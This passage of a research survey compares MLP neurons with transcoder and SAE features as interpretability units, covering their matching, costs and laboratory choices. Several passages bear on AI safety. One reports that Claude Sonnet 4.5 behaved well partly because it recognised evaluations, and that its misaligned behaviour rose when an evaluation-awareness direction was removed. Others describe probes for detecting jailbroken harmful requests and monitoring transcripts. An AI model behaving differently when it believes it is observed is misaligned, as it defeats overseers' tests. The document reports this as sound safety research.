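The researchers then initialized each feature with the input direction of a randomly chosen sign-split neuron, plus a little noise. After training, 92% of the features still had an input cosine above 0.5 with some neuron, compared with 11% after an ordinary random start. Reconstruction was only slightly worse. With 32 active features, the fraction of variance unexplained was 0.209, against 0.195 for the ordinary start. Transcoders that reconstruct the layer about equally well can therefore differ greatly in how many of their features resemble neurons, so that number partly reflects how the transcoder was trained and not only how the model works.

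### A study that found few matches

Ye and colleagues had reached a seemingly opposite result in 2025. They took a Gemma Scope transcoder with 16,384 features at layer 13 of Gemma-2-2B and compared each feature's output vector with those of the layer's 9,216 neurons. The highest cosine similarity was below 0.3 for 66% of the features and above 0.9 for only 3.2%. Among the neurons, 41% had no similar feature and 5.7% had a close one.

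Much of the conflict arises because the studies counted different things. Ye and colleagues counted features, and by that measure Shabalin and Piotrowski also find that most features in a dictionary match no neuron. If the 3.2% of features were active ten times as often as the rest, they would supply about a quarter of the activations. The 0.9 threshold is also much stricter than 0.6 or 0.7, and nearly a third of the features fell between 0.3 and 0.9.

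The threshold can't fully explain the difference, though. In Shabalin and Piotrowski's smallest transcoder for layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, 56% of the neurons had a feature whose output direction had a cosine of 0.9 or above with theirs, ten times the figure for Gemma-2-2B. The two comparisons differ in model, depth (layer 13 is halfway through Gemma-2-2B) and training method. Ye and colleagues also looked for the highest cosine without allowing for sign, so a feature that copied the negative half of a neuron would have counted as a mismatch. Gemma models also rescale each MLP's output, and Shabalin and Piotrowski correct for this before comparing directions. Ye and colleagues describe no such correction, and leaving it out may have lowered their cosines.

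They compared the exemplars of matched pairs by eye to check how well the cosine between output vectors tracks shared meaning. Pairs below 0.3 almost never shared a meaning, and pairs above 0.9 did a little over 60% of the time. Even nearly identical output vectors therefore don't guarantee a shared meaning, which supports requiring a match on the input side too.

One annotator also rated features and neurons for interpretability. Of the transcoder features that resembled no neuron, 20 of 43 were interpretable, about the same proportion as for features that closely matched a neuron (23 of 50). Only 9 of 50 neurons without a similar feature were interpretable. The transcoder therefore seems to skip mostly neurons that people can't interpret, and the features it has in their place are more often interpretable. Ye and colleagues suggest that it may have broken neurons down into simpler parts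 or learned features that the layer doesn't have, but they can't tell which from their analysis.

### Word pairs and "red"

Specific word pairs are the clearest case where transcoders have features that single neurons lack. Shabalin and Piotrowski collected 1,500 common pairs, such as "social security" and "prime factors", from web text. For each pair, they trained a classifier on one transcoder feature or one neuron to distinguish texts that contain the pair from texts that contain only one of its words. In the first layer of Gemma 3 4B, the average AUC was 0.988 with one transcoder feature and 0.891 with one neuron. With eight neurons the average rose to 0.991, so the layer does carry the information, but it is spread over several neurons.

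The earlier figures for top exemplars were measured on the units that these classifiers picked. Those exemplars contained the pair for 75.6% of the transcoder features and almost none of the neurons. All of these units came from the first six layers, where neuron features are least common, so the result fits the prevalence figures. The transcoders' advantage was much smaller on Qwen 3 4B.

In 113 other classification tasks on broader concepts, including sentiment, toxic language and code, a single neuron did at least as well as a single transcoder feature in all eight models.

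The word "red" shows how a transcoder can combine neurons. On the prompt that asks for a translation of the Russian word for "red", neurons 5,039 and 7,405 are active, and so is neuron 10,102, which responds to "red" and similar-sounding words such as "ted" and "teddy". None of the three is specific to "red". One of the researchers' own top-k transcoders has two features that respond to "red", and neither matches a single neuron closely enough on both sides to count as a neuron feature.

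The output directions of the two "red" features are close to weighted sums of a few neurons' directions. For one feature, neuron 5,039 alone gives a cosine of 0.73, and a combination of four neurons gives 0.85. For the other, the cosine rises from 0.58 to 0.78. Both features are active at once on this prompt, so the transcoder has split "red" in two. This example covers only one word in one transcoder.

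A broader measurement suggests that such combinations are common. When a Gemma Scope feature is active, the neuron whose weights are most similar to the feature's is among the 128 strongest in the layer 63% of the time. At least one of the next three most similar neurons is among them 75% of the time. A given neuron would be among them about 1% of the time by chance.

### What would show that the other features are real

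The study tested 13 transcoders, all from base models without mixture-of-experts layers, on mostly English text. The seed test covers one layer in each of two small models, and the measurement of how far features move from their random start covers one layer in one of them. The Jacobian describes only very small changes in the input, but suppressing a concept is a large change. The study only briefly checked cross-layer transcoders, which Anthropic used for its first circuits, on two small models. In those, the more a feature wrote to later layers, the less its input direction resembled any neuron's. That would be worrying if neurons are the real parts, and *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* gives an independent reason to distrust such features.

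Matching weights can also miss real structure. In another experiment, Shabalin and Piotrowski trained a copy of one Gemma 3 4B layer with a quarter as many neurons. Only 6.3% of the original neurons had a match in the copy at a threshold of 0.7, yet the copy reproduced most of the layer's output. One original neuron, which responds to opening parentheses, had no match at all. Several of the copy's neurons for other punctuation together produced its effect, each pushing the output slightly in the right direction. A transcoder could split a neuron's function across several features in the same way, and a test that looks for a single match would miss it.

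Researchers could next measure the Jacobian agreement of only the 54,000 stable JumpReLU features that match no neuron. If it were well above 0.05, the features would be tracking something the layer does. Otherwise, their stability might come from regularities in the text, which any dictionary can pick up even from a random model. Training two more transcoders on a copy of the layer with random weights would test this, because features that come from the text should recur there too.

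A stronger test would be to remove a feature that combines several neurons, such as "red", by removing its output direction from the original model's layer. Researchers could compare the effect with that of removing an equally large random mixture of the same neurons. If removing the feature's direction stopped the model from answering "red" but didn't affect its answers of "transparent" and "display", while removing the random mixture damaged all three, the combination would be a unit that the model uses. Repeating this for a few hundred randomly chosen features, not only those with convincing descriptions, would give the fraction of the remaining dictionary that is worth describing separately.

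## What each kind of list costs

Neurons come with the model, while a dictionary has to be trained. Describing a neuron costs about as much as describing a dictionary feature. For Llama-3.1-8B, describing every neuron costs nearly as much as describing every feature in one modest dictionary per layer. The width of the dictionary, the scoring method and the training budget affect the total cost far more than the choice between neurons and features.

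### Counting the units in Llama

Llama has 458,752 neurons, or 917,504 sign-split neurons. He and colleagues' 256 dictionaries consist of one with 32,768 features and one with 131,072 at each of 128 places in the model:

128 × 32,768 + 128 × 131,072 = 20,971,520 features

The full set of 21 million features is a poor comparison with neurons, because it also covers attention and the residual stream and includes both a narrow and a wide dictionary at each place. Neurons cover only the MLP layers, so the closest match is one transcoder per layer. That gives 1,048,576 features with the narrow transcoders, 14% more than the number of sign-split neurons, and 4,194,304 with the wide ones.

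### The price of the descriptions

Choi and colleagues paid $15,951 for the explainer's tokens and $5,174 for 2,891 GPU-hours of simulation. That comes to $21,125, or 4.6 cents per neuron and 2.3 cents per description, since each neuron has two. The total doesn't include the cost of running Llama over the source texts to find the exemplars.

The explainer cost $15,951, nearly all of it for reading exemplars. It read 50.8 billion tokens and wrote 0.6 billion, or about 2,200 tokens read and 26 written for each of the 23 million candidate descriptions. The total is consistent with prices of 30 cents per million tokens read and $1.20 per million written, which would put the cost of reading at about $15,200.

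EleutherAI's pipeline writes one description per unit and doesn't choose among candidates. Paulo and colleagues estimate that a million descriptions cost $200. Scoring costs much more, because Llama 70B has to read 100 test texts per unit. For every 100,000 units, fuzzing costs $676 and detection $588, so running both tests on a million units costs $12,640. (The $200 looks low. Forty exemplars of 32 tokens each would cost over $400 per million units at the token price that the scoring figures imply. But even $400 would be only about 3% of the total.)

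The table shows the cost of describing each kind of list with each pipeline. The Transluce column uses 2.3 cents per description, and the last two columns use EleutherAI's estimates.

| List | Units | Transluce's pipeline | EleutherAI's, with both scores | EleutherAI's, no scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-split neurons | 917,504 | $21,100 | $11,800 | $180 |
| One narrow transcoder per layer | 1,048,576 | $24,100 | $13,500 | $210 |
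| One wide transcoder per layer | 4,194,304 | $96,600 | $53,900 | $840 |
| All 256 dictionaries | 20,971,520 | $482,900 | $269,300 | $4,200 |

Describing narrow transcoders instead of neurons costs 14% more in every column. Using a different pipeline on the same neurons can raise the cost more than a hundredfold. Transluce's descriptions cost 87 times as much to write as EleutherAI's. A factor of 25 comes from Transluce writing 25 candidates, and the remaining factor of 3.5 comes from longer prompts and a higher token price.

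The choice of scorer matters as much. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet in place of Llama 70B, fuzzing and detection together would cost about $107,000 for Llama's sign-split neurons. Having Claude simulate activations one token at a time would cost about $2 million. Paulo and colleagues' cheapest score, which uses a small model to measure the similarity between a description and each test text, would cost about $460. These prices date from 2024 and 2025, so the ratios are a better guide than the dollar amounts. Paulo and colleagues also didn't count the possible saving from caching about 70% of the tokens in their fuzzing and detection prompts.

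Simulation is expensive when a large model does it from a long prompt, but Transluce's fine-tuned simulator is cheap. Choi and colleagues estimate that scoring one description per unit would take 116 GPU-hours, or about $210 at the hourly rate they paid, so most of the $5,174 went to scoring the 24 candidates per unit that they discarded. Each score uses 25 texts. Scoring a text with this simulator costs about a sixth as much as detection, even though Transluce's texts are three times as long.

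Either pipeline costs much less than paying people to write the descriptions. Transluce's human annotator took 3.6 minutes per description, and at that rate describing the neurons alone would take 55,000 hours, or more than 27 years of full-time work.

Five labels for every sign-split neuron would cost about $106,000 at Transluce's price, slightly more than describing the wide transcoders.

### Training the dictionaries

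Published budgets for training dictionaries vary widely. At the high end, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, describe a collection of more than 400 SAEs, with more than 30 million features in total, for Google's Gemma 2 models. They trained each SAE on 4 to 16 billion tokens, stored about 20 pebibytes of activations and used more than 20% of GPT-3's training compute. Google DeepMind (2024) also gives the total as about 15% of the training compute of Gemma 2 9B, one of the models covered.

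Lieberum and colleagues report that an SAE with 131,000 features took 45 milliseconds to process a batch of 4,096 activations on eight of Google's TPUv3 chips. At that speed, training on eight billion tokens, or about 1.95 million batches, takes 24 hours. Training 32 such dictionaries, one for each layer of a model like Llama, would take about 6,200 chip-hours, roughly twice the GPU-hours that Transluce spent on simulation (though the chips differ). Lieberum and colleagues also trained several versions of each SAE at different sparsity levels, more than 2,000 SAEs in all.

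Its successor was larger still. McDougall and colleagues stored about 110 petabytes and trained more than a trillion parameters for the Gemma 3 collection.

Smaller budgets also produce working dictionaries. *Aligned Training* (2026) reports training an SAE for a small model on 50 million tokens in about 13 minutes on one H100 GPU. *CLT-Forge* (2026), a software library for training cross-layer transcoders, took 17 hours on eight H100s to train one for Llama-3.2-1B on 300 million tokens. That transcoder has 65,536 features in each of 16 layers, for a total of 1,048,576, the same number as the narrow transcoders for the larger Llama. The 136 GPU-hours would cost a few hundred dollars, so describing the features with either pipeline and scoring them would cost far more than training the transcoder.

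The larger Llama would need more compute because its vectors are longer and the model takes longer to run. Each feature in a per-layer transcoder has an input direction and an output direction, each with 4,096 numbers, so the 32 narrow transcoders have 8.6 billion parameters, slightly more than Llama itself. The full set of 256 dictionaries has about 172 billion. In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature also needs a separate output direction for every later layer. With 32 layers, features have 16.5 output directions on average, and the total is about 75 billion parameters. McDougall and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders for only the two smallest Gemma 3 models.

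### Storing activations, or not

Training a dictionary uses activations faster than a model can produce them, so large projects save them to disk first. A single activation vector from Llama's residual stream takes up 8 kibibytes, about 4,000 times as much as the token it came from. Lieberum and colleagues calculate that storing activations for 10 to 100 days typically costs at most a tenth as much as generating them again. Without that much storage, He and colleagues generated activations as they trained. This lets a single A100 GPU train an SAE on a model of Llama's size, but training a second dictionary at the same place in the model means generating the same activations again.

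A more recent result cuts the storage. Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*, kept the total amount of training fixed and varied how many of the activations were distinct, repeating a smaller set as often as necessary. At 1.28 billion tokens of training on one layer of Llama, storing every activation once takes 9.54 tebibytes. The table shows the smallest set they tested that came within 0.005 of the best explained variance:

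| Features | Distinct activations | Storage | Best explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 20 million | 153 GiB | 0.653 |
| 32,000 | 40 million | 305 GiB | 0.681 |
| 64,000 | 80 million | 610 GiB | 0.703 |
| 128,000 | 160 million | 1.19 TiB | 0.720 |

Wider dictionaries need a greater variety of activations because they contain rarer features. If samples were independent, a feature active once in 10 million tokens would have a 14% chance of being missing from 20 million activations, but about a one in ten million chance of being missing from 160 million. Repeating the same activations doesn't add missing features.

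Computation falls less than storage, because the SAE still processes 1.28 billion activations. If generating an activation takes four times as much computation as training on it, the 32,000-feature dictionary would need 32 times less storage but only about 4.4 times less computation. Koriagin and colleagues didn't measure running times. They tested SAEs on the residual stream, and a transcoder would need about twice the storage because it trains on both the input and the output of a layer.

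### When the model changes

Either kind of list needs new descriptions for a new model, but a dictionary also has to be trained again. A fine-tuned version of the same model may need little extra training. When He and colleagues applied residual-stream SAEs from the base Llama to the instruction-tuned version, the results were clearly worse only at the last layer. McDougall and colleagues started with a base model's dictionaries and continued training them on chat responses, which took less time than training from scratch.

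Other groups have trained a second set of SAEs anyway. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) provides SAEs for seven of Alibaba's Qwen models, six of them base versions. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a separate set for instruction-tuned Qwen3 models, partly because those are closer to what people use. This set also covers attention and MLP outputs, whereas Qwen-Scope covers only the residual stream.

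Once a laboratory has published a dictionary or a set of descriptions, as with both lists for Llama-3.1-8B, others can use it without repeating the work.

### Finding text for rare features

Paulo and colleagues' pipeline needs 140 active texts per feature, counting exemplars and test texts. They ran 10 million tokens of web text through Gemma 2 9B and an SAE with 131,000 features. About 30% of the features were active no more than 200 times, and 15% were never active. On text closer to the SAE's training data, those shares fell to 15% and 1%. On the web text, about 10% of the features in a 16,000-feature SAE were active fewer than 200 times.

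Collecting 140 examples of a feature active on one token in a million would take about 140 million tokens of text. The model and the encoder both have to process all of it, although one pass covers every feature in the model. A neuron in an ordinary MLP layer has an activation on every token, so any corpus provides some exemplars. Finding its strongest activations still takes a lot of text, and Transluce used 10 billion tokens of web pages. With less text, Transluce would have had weaker exemplars for a neuron, while a rare feature might have had none.

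### A model with 254 million neurons

The comparison changes in mixture-of-experts models, which divide a layer's neurons among many small MLPs called experts. Moonshot AI's model card for *Kimi K3*, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters, lists 93 layers. One has an ordinary MLP. Each of the other 92 has 896 experts, of which a token uses 16, plus 2 shared experts. If the shared experts are as wide as the others, at 3,072 neurons, the total is

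92 × 898 × 3,072 = 253,796,352 neurons

The one ordinary layer adds comparatively few, bringing the total to about 508 million sign-split neurons, 553 times as many as in Llama. Describing them would cost about $11.7 million with Transluce's pipeline and $6.5 million with EleutherAI's, including scores.

The size of a dictionary doesn't have to grow with the number of experts. *Qwen-Scope* offers SAEs with 32,000 and 128,000 features per layer for two mixture-of-experts models. At 128,000 features per layer, dictionaries for Kimi K3 would have 12.2 million features and cost about $281,000 to describe with Transluce's pipeline. The widest Qwen dictionaries have 64 features for each number in the residual stream. At that ratio, Kimi K3 would have 42.7 million features, which would cost about $982,000 to describe. In Llama, neurons were slightly cheaper to describe than the narrow transcoders,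 but in Kimi K3, neurons would cost 12 to 42 times as much as these dictionaries.

The price per unit doesn't reflect how much of the model each list covers. Each of those layers in Kimi K3 has 2.8 million neurons, and a dictionary with 128,000 features would probably miss much of what they do. *Qwen-Scope*'s SAEs also read the residual stream, so they don't cover the experts' computation.

Neurons also lose the advantage of easily found exemplars in a mixture-of-experts model. An average expert receives one token in 56, so its neurons need 56 times as much text to receive as many tokens as a Llama neuron does. Each token also passes through 104 billion active parameters, compared with 8 billion in Llama. Finding exemplars therefore takes about 700 times as much compute as in Llama, and more for experts that the model seldom uses.

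Researchers could put off most of the description cost. They can collect exemplars for all the neurons in one pass over a corpus, then run the explainer on a neuron only when it turns up in a circuit. At 4.6 cents each, descriptions of the 257 neurons in the Dallas circuit would cost about $12. But someone who wants to search the whole model for neurons related to deception needs all the descriptions in advance.

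### What it costs to read

The dictionaries in He et al. have 50 active features per token, so with one transcoder per layer, a reader has 1,600 descriptions to read for each token. A list of the 50 strongest neurons in each layer is just as long. A wide dictionary takes four times as much work to describe as a narrow one but no more to read, because both have 50 active features per token.

The maker of a dictionary sets a target for how many features are active per token. McDougall and colleagues provide dictionaries for every layer with targets of 10 and 100, which on a 32-layer model would mean 320 or 3,200 descriptions per token. The shorter list is quicker to read but less accurate.

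At 26 tokens per description, the 1,600 descriptions for one prompt token come to about 41,600 tokens. For a 20-token prompt, the total is more than 800,000 tokens, although many units recur from one token to the next. No one will read that much to understand one answer, so a person or a program has to filter the descriptions first, for example by circuit tracing.

An AI agent can read a whole list more easily than a person can. Llama's 917,504 neuron descriptions total about 24 million tokens, which would take a person roughly 1,200 hours to read. At the per-token price of Transluce's explainer, a language model could read them for about $7 and the 21 million feature descriptions for about $160. Kimi K3's neuron descriptions would total about 13 billion tokens and cost about $4,000 to read once.

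Making sense of the descriptions takes work beyond reading them. Choi and colleagues found that even readable descriptions need further sorting before people can use them. The automatic grouping in Transluce's interface sometimes fails to find informative groups.

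## Which units the laboratories chose, 2024 to 2026

Google DeepMind gave SAE research lower priority in 2025, Anthropic moved its circuit tracing to transcoders, and OpenAI trained models with more readable neurons. In October 2026 an Anthropic researcher co-wrote the paper on transcoder features that copy neurons. The reasons the researchers gave only partly support reading these events as a shift from features back to neurons.

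### Google DeepMind's test on harmful requests

In July 2024 Lieberum and colleagues released Google DeepMind's first open collection of SAEs. In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, from the same team, asked whether SAEs helped detect prompts in which the user wants something harmful, even when a jailbreak disguises the request. This task can be scored without reading any descriptions.

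The standard tool for this is a linear probe, a classifier that learns one direction w from labelled examples. For a residual-stream vector x,

score = w·x + b

The SAE version uses the activations of only k features, so the classifier is

score = v₁f₁ + v₂f₂ + … + vₖfₖ + b

The team expected the linear probe to do better on familiar prompts and the SAE version to do better on unfamiliar ones. A probe that can use the whole vector may fit accidental patterns in its training examples, and a probe limited to a few clean features should be less prone to this.

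The researchers worked at layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, with 4,046 training prompts, 1,014 validation prompts and 3,850 unfamiliar prompts. The training prompts combined harmful requests from one public benchmark with harmless instructions from another dataset, and the researchers wrapped some of them in jailbreaks such as a role-play scene. The unfamiliar prompts came from other sources and used two jailbreaks that the classifiers had not been trained on. Some were harmless prompts that looked harmful, such as a request to repeat a dangerous question in capital letters.

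The linear probe's AUC, here the chance that it scores a harmful prompt higher than a harmless one, was 1.0 on the first two sets and above 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts. A single SAE feature couldn't fit even the training set. About 20 features could, but they did distinctly worse than the linear probe on the unfamiliar prompts, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

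The researchers also trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction instead of the original vector. The table gives the resulting drop in performance.

| SAE | Training prompts | Validation prompts | Unfamiliar prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope | 0.0009 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| Gemma Scope, trained further on chat data | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

This probe could use every feature, so choosing the wrong 20 features can't explain its losses. If the figures are in AUC, like the main results, the probe would misorder about one in 20 pairs of unfamiliar prompts when using the first SAE's reconstruction, compared with fewer than one in 1,000 when using the original vector. Some of the information about harmful intent is therefore in the error term, and it matters most for text that an auditor can't collect in advance.

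### What the team took from it

Smith and colleagues listed several explanations that they couldn't distinguish between. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, and then even a perfect SAE would fail the test. The SAE may have missed the relevant concepts or learned them badly. Or it may represent the misleading cues as cleanly as the real ones, so that limiting a classifier to a few features doesn't favor the real ones.

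They also pointed out that SAEs had helped the linear probe. Early on, a feature that responded to question marks was among the best at separating harmful from harmless prompts, because only the harmless dataset contained questions. The team then removed such differences from the data. Otherwise, the linear probe would presumably have learned them too.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found that simpler methods can also detect these flaws. Across many datasets, their SAE classifiers seldom beat ordinary ones. The confirmation is not fully independent, because Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both studies. The 113 classification tasks on which single neurons matched single transcoder features also come from this work. Dictionaries had not beaten an ordinary classifier on those tasks, so the match is weak evidence that either neurons or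 dictionaries are useful.

Sam Marks, who led the *Sparse Feature Circuits* study, disputed what the harmful-intent experiment tests. Marks wrote that even if an SAE split a model's activations perfectly into readable concepts, a classifier that uses a few of them might still do no better on new data. On this view, the result is evidence against using interpretability to build classifiers, whatever the units. Marks thought a fairer test would let people use the features' descriptions to decide which ones a classifier may rely on.

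In the same exchange Nanda replied that the experiment was only one reason for the decision. He said that other practical uses had also failed, including attempts to make models unlearn dangerous knowledge. Known faults such as absorption and missing features had accumulated, and the few successes seemed contrived or involved discovery. In the published post, Smith and colleagues wrote that no single negative result was strong evidence, that SAEs would remain in their toolkit, and that they were not giving up on them for good.

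Many researchers had hoped that SAEs would lead to a complete and accurate list of what a model represents, and Marks conceded that they had good reason to be disappointed. Marks had never shared that hope, and doubted that exhaustive interpretability would be much more valuable than a rough version.

By late 2025 the Google DeepMind team had turned the decision into a general policy. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends choosing a concrete task first and trying the simplest methods on it. The team says it spent much of 2024 improving reconstruction at a given sparsity without knowing what better scores would make possible.

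Claude Sonnet 4.5 had shown no misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests, partly because it recognised them as tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction for evaluation awareness from the model's activations, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. The best direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAE features did no better.

The DeepMind team did not test neurons, so its results are not evidence in their favour. It recommends using SAEs to discover things nobody thought to look for, and building a labelled dataset once the target is clear. In their November 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues list this "pragmatic" approach and the "ambitious" pursuit of complete understanding as separate research orientations. DeepMind's team moved from the ambitious approach towards the pragmatic one.

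### The dictionaries that DeepMind released afterwards

On 19 December 2025, nine months after the March post, the same team released Gemma Scope 2. McDougall and colleagues call it, to their knowledge, the largest open release of interpretability tools by an AI laboratory, so a lack of compute had evidently not held DeepMind back.

Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* describes dictionaries for the base and chat versions of five sizes of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Every layer has SAEs for the residual stream, the attention output and the MLP output, as well as transcoders with and without a skip connection. There are also crosscoders, which are dictionaries that rebuild the activations of several layers (here four) at once. The team recommends residual-stream SAEs for finding features related to a behaviour and transcoders with the skip connection for tracing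 circuits. For tracing circuits in the larger models, it suggests using 16,000 features per layer instead of 262,000, because wide dictionaries take so much computation.

The announcement repeats that fundamental SAE research is no longer a priority and offers the dictionaries as a tool for others. But Gemma Scope 2's training uses one result of that research by penalising features that are active too often. Smith and colleagues had found that some SAE features are active on a large share of tokens and are often hard to interpret, and that an ordinary average of description scores hides the problem. Suppose a dictionary has 99,000 features for specific word pairs, each scoring 0.95, and 1,000 vague features, each scoring 0.55, that supply 90% of the activations. The average score is 0.946. Weighted by how often each feature is active, it is 0.59, which better reflects how well the descriptions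 work on ordinary text.

The same weighting would change comparisons between neurons and features. A plain average over a transcoder's features mostly reflects those that match no neuron. In many later layers, a weighted average would depend about equally on those features and on the few that copy a neuron.

### Anthropic's several tools

When Anthropic moved from SAEs to transcoders, it switched from one kind of dictionary to another. Ameisen and colleagues call raw neurons the natural starting point but reject them because they are polysemantic. They chose transcoders over SAEs because transcoders allow direct links between features. They acknowledge that a cross-layer transcoder takes substantial resources up front, but they use the same one for every circuit they trace with it, and they judge that the clearer circuits justify using those resources.

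Anthropic's researchers continued to use SAEs to study transcripts. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) write in *Circuits Updates* that the researchers typically find a worrying transcript, look for the important features active in it, such as distress or evaluation awareness, and then use those features to monitor other transcripts or trace circuits. They say this method is still unwieldy because SAEs give a separate set of features for every token, and many of those features concern syntax or particular words.

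One approach is to average the residual stream over a whole conversation turn and train an SAE on the averages. A 500-token reply with 50 active features per token produces 25,000 activations to read, but the averaged version produces only 50. In one example, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct wrongly gave 95 as the highest number below 100 that does not contain a 9. The strongest ordinary per-token features were about digits and arithmetic, while the strongest turn-averaged feature was about wrong answers to number puzzles.

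In a comparison by Claude Sonnet 4.6, turn-averaged features described a turn more completely than ordinary features 77% of the time. They were worse for identifying the right turn among ten (74% against 95%), because ordinary features often contain the turn's exact phrases. A list of MLP neurons would also be too long, so returning to neurons would not have solved that problem.

Anthropic's recent publications don't show such a return either. RSS Parrot's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, an automatic copy of the company's interpretability feed, has six entries from April to July 2026, none of them about MLP neurons. Two are short updates on dictionary features, including one in *Circuits Updates* by Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026) on predicting which features will change a model's behaviour. The other four cover emotion concepts, attention heads, natural language autoencoders and the representations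 that Claude can report on.

The October 2026 paper is better read as the work of two researchers than as a company decision. Shabalin, who was at Georgia Tech and in the Anthropic Fellows Program, and Piotrowski, who worked at Anthropic, contributed equally. Both were already familiar with dictionaries, and Piotrowski had built a public circuit-tracing tool for transcoders with Michael Hanna.

Their paper uses neurons to study a problem that also interests Anthropic's SAE researchers. They made Gemma 3 27B show signs of distress by giving it impossible arithmetic puzzles and a user who kept rejecting its answers. They traced the behaviour through the model's neurons, using Claude Haiku to filter the candidates, and found some related to distress and apology. They still recommend transcoders for studying very specific concepts or the early layers, and they call for better ways to account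 for structure that single neurons don't capture.

### Transluce, OpenAI and Goodfire

Transluce is the only organisation here that used neurons throughout, though its reasons changed. In 2024 its main reason was to avoid the cost of training SAEs. By 2026 Arora and colleagues were arguing that neurons are as sparse a basis for circuits as SAE features, and avoiding that cost had become an added benefit.

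OpenAI has worked with nearly every kind of unit. It described GPT-2's neurons in 2023, used an SAE on GPT-4o in 2025 to study emergent misalignment, and later that year trained its weight-sparse models. Gao and colleagues hope eventually to train a moderately large model that people can interpret completely, perhaps one as capable as GPT-3 (2020). They think the expense makes it unlikely that anyone will ever train a frontier model this way. OpenAI therefore chose weight-sparse models for their units, despite the expense. The neurons it favours belong to specially trained models, so its choice doesn't show that the ordinary neurons of an existing model are good units.

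In January 2025 Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools, published *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B*, which introduced one SAE for each model, at layers 50 and 19 respectively. Goodfire used the same SAEs in its commercial service for finding and changing features, and judged them partly by how well a model adopted a requested manner, such as talking like a pirate. Tom McGrath, one of the SAEs' developers, responded to DeepMind's decision by saying that Goodfire cared about the goal and not the details of the method. McGrath valued unsupervised learning because it can reveal something new. The research Goodfire lists from after this release up to early 2026 includes work on memorisation and on biomarkers for Alzheimer's disease.

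### Public dictionaries in 2026

New SAEs for open models kept appearing in 2026, mostly from outside the large American laboratories. Neuronpedia, which hosts more than 50 million features and other vectors, lists SAEs for Gemma 4, Qwen 3.5 and two sizes of Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, as well as Alibaba's Qwen-Scope. DeepMind's most recent dictionaries on the site are for Gemma 3. The Gemma 4 SAEs, dated May, came from Decode Research, one of the site's supporters (Neuronpedia, 2026).

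Much of this supply depends on a few people. David Chanin is credited with five of the listed releases, including those for Gemma 4, Qwen 3.5 and the smaller Olmo 3. If one person decided to stop, it could look like a change of opinion in the field. Neuronpedia's own news has also moved towards other tools. In May and June 2026 it announced more SAEs as additions to posts about natural language autoencoders and attention heads, and its posts from July to October lead with other methods and software.

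A count of releases would underestimate interest in neurons, because nobody has to release them separately. If a laboratory switched from transcoders to neurons, it would stop releasing transcoders, and outsiders couldn't tell whether it had switched or lost interest in both.

### Units, usefulness and cost

The table sorts the main decisions by the reason that the researchers gave.

| Decision | Main reason given | What the reason concerns |
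|---|---|---|
| Transluce describes neurons, 2024 | No dictionary to train | Cost |
| Goodfire releases SAEs, January 2025 | Finding and changing features | Usefulness |
| Google DeepMind gives SAE research lower priority, March 2025 | Simple methods did better on practical tasks | Usefulness |
| Anthropic traces circuits with transcoders, March 2025 | Direct links between features | Units, both from dictionaries |
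| OpenAI trains weight-sparse models, November 2025 | Neurons with few connections are easier to explain | Units, in a new kind of model |
| Arora and colleagues trace neuron circuits, 2026 | Circuits as small as those of SAE features | Units |
| Shabalin and Piotrowski compare neurons and transcoders, October 2026 | Neurons account for much of what transcoders learn reliably | Units |

Only the last two rows of the table concern evidence that an ordinary model's neurons can compete with dictionary features. One comes from a group that already used neurons and the other from two researchers whose laboratory still uses dictionaries, so no laboratory in the table replaced features with neurons. Whether staffing influenced the choices is harder to judge from outside, and the closest thing to a staffing reason is DeepMind's view that its researchers' time was better spent elsewhere.

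DeepMind's decision is still informative because the team had a stake in the opposite result. Nanda had reproduced Anthropic's first dictionary results and co-written an early transcoder paper, and colleagues had built Gemma Scope. Self-interest is therefore unlikely to explain why they reported that their tool did worse than a simpler one and published the numbers. But their evidence concerns SAE features and a concept they could already label. It doesn't bear on whether neurons or transcoder features would make a better list for someone who doesn't yet know what to look for.

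Continued use of dictionaries is weaker evidence, because it partly reflects what is already available. Google DeepMind advises researchers who already have trained cross-layer transcoders to treat circuit tracing as a standard tool, but tells others to begin with simpler methods. Availability may also explain the choice in *AuditBench*, whose agent read features at layer 50 of Llama 3.3 70B, the layer for which Goodfire had published an SAE. Describing the positive and negative activations of that model's roughly 2.3 million neurons would cost about $105,000 at Transluce's price, so an auditor may use the SAE simply to avoid that cost.
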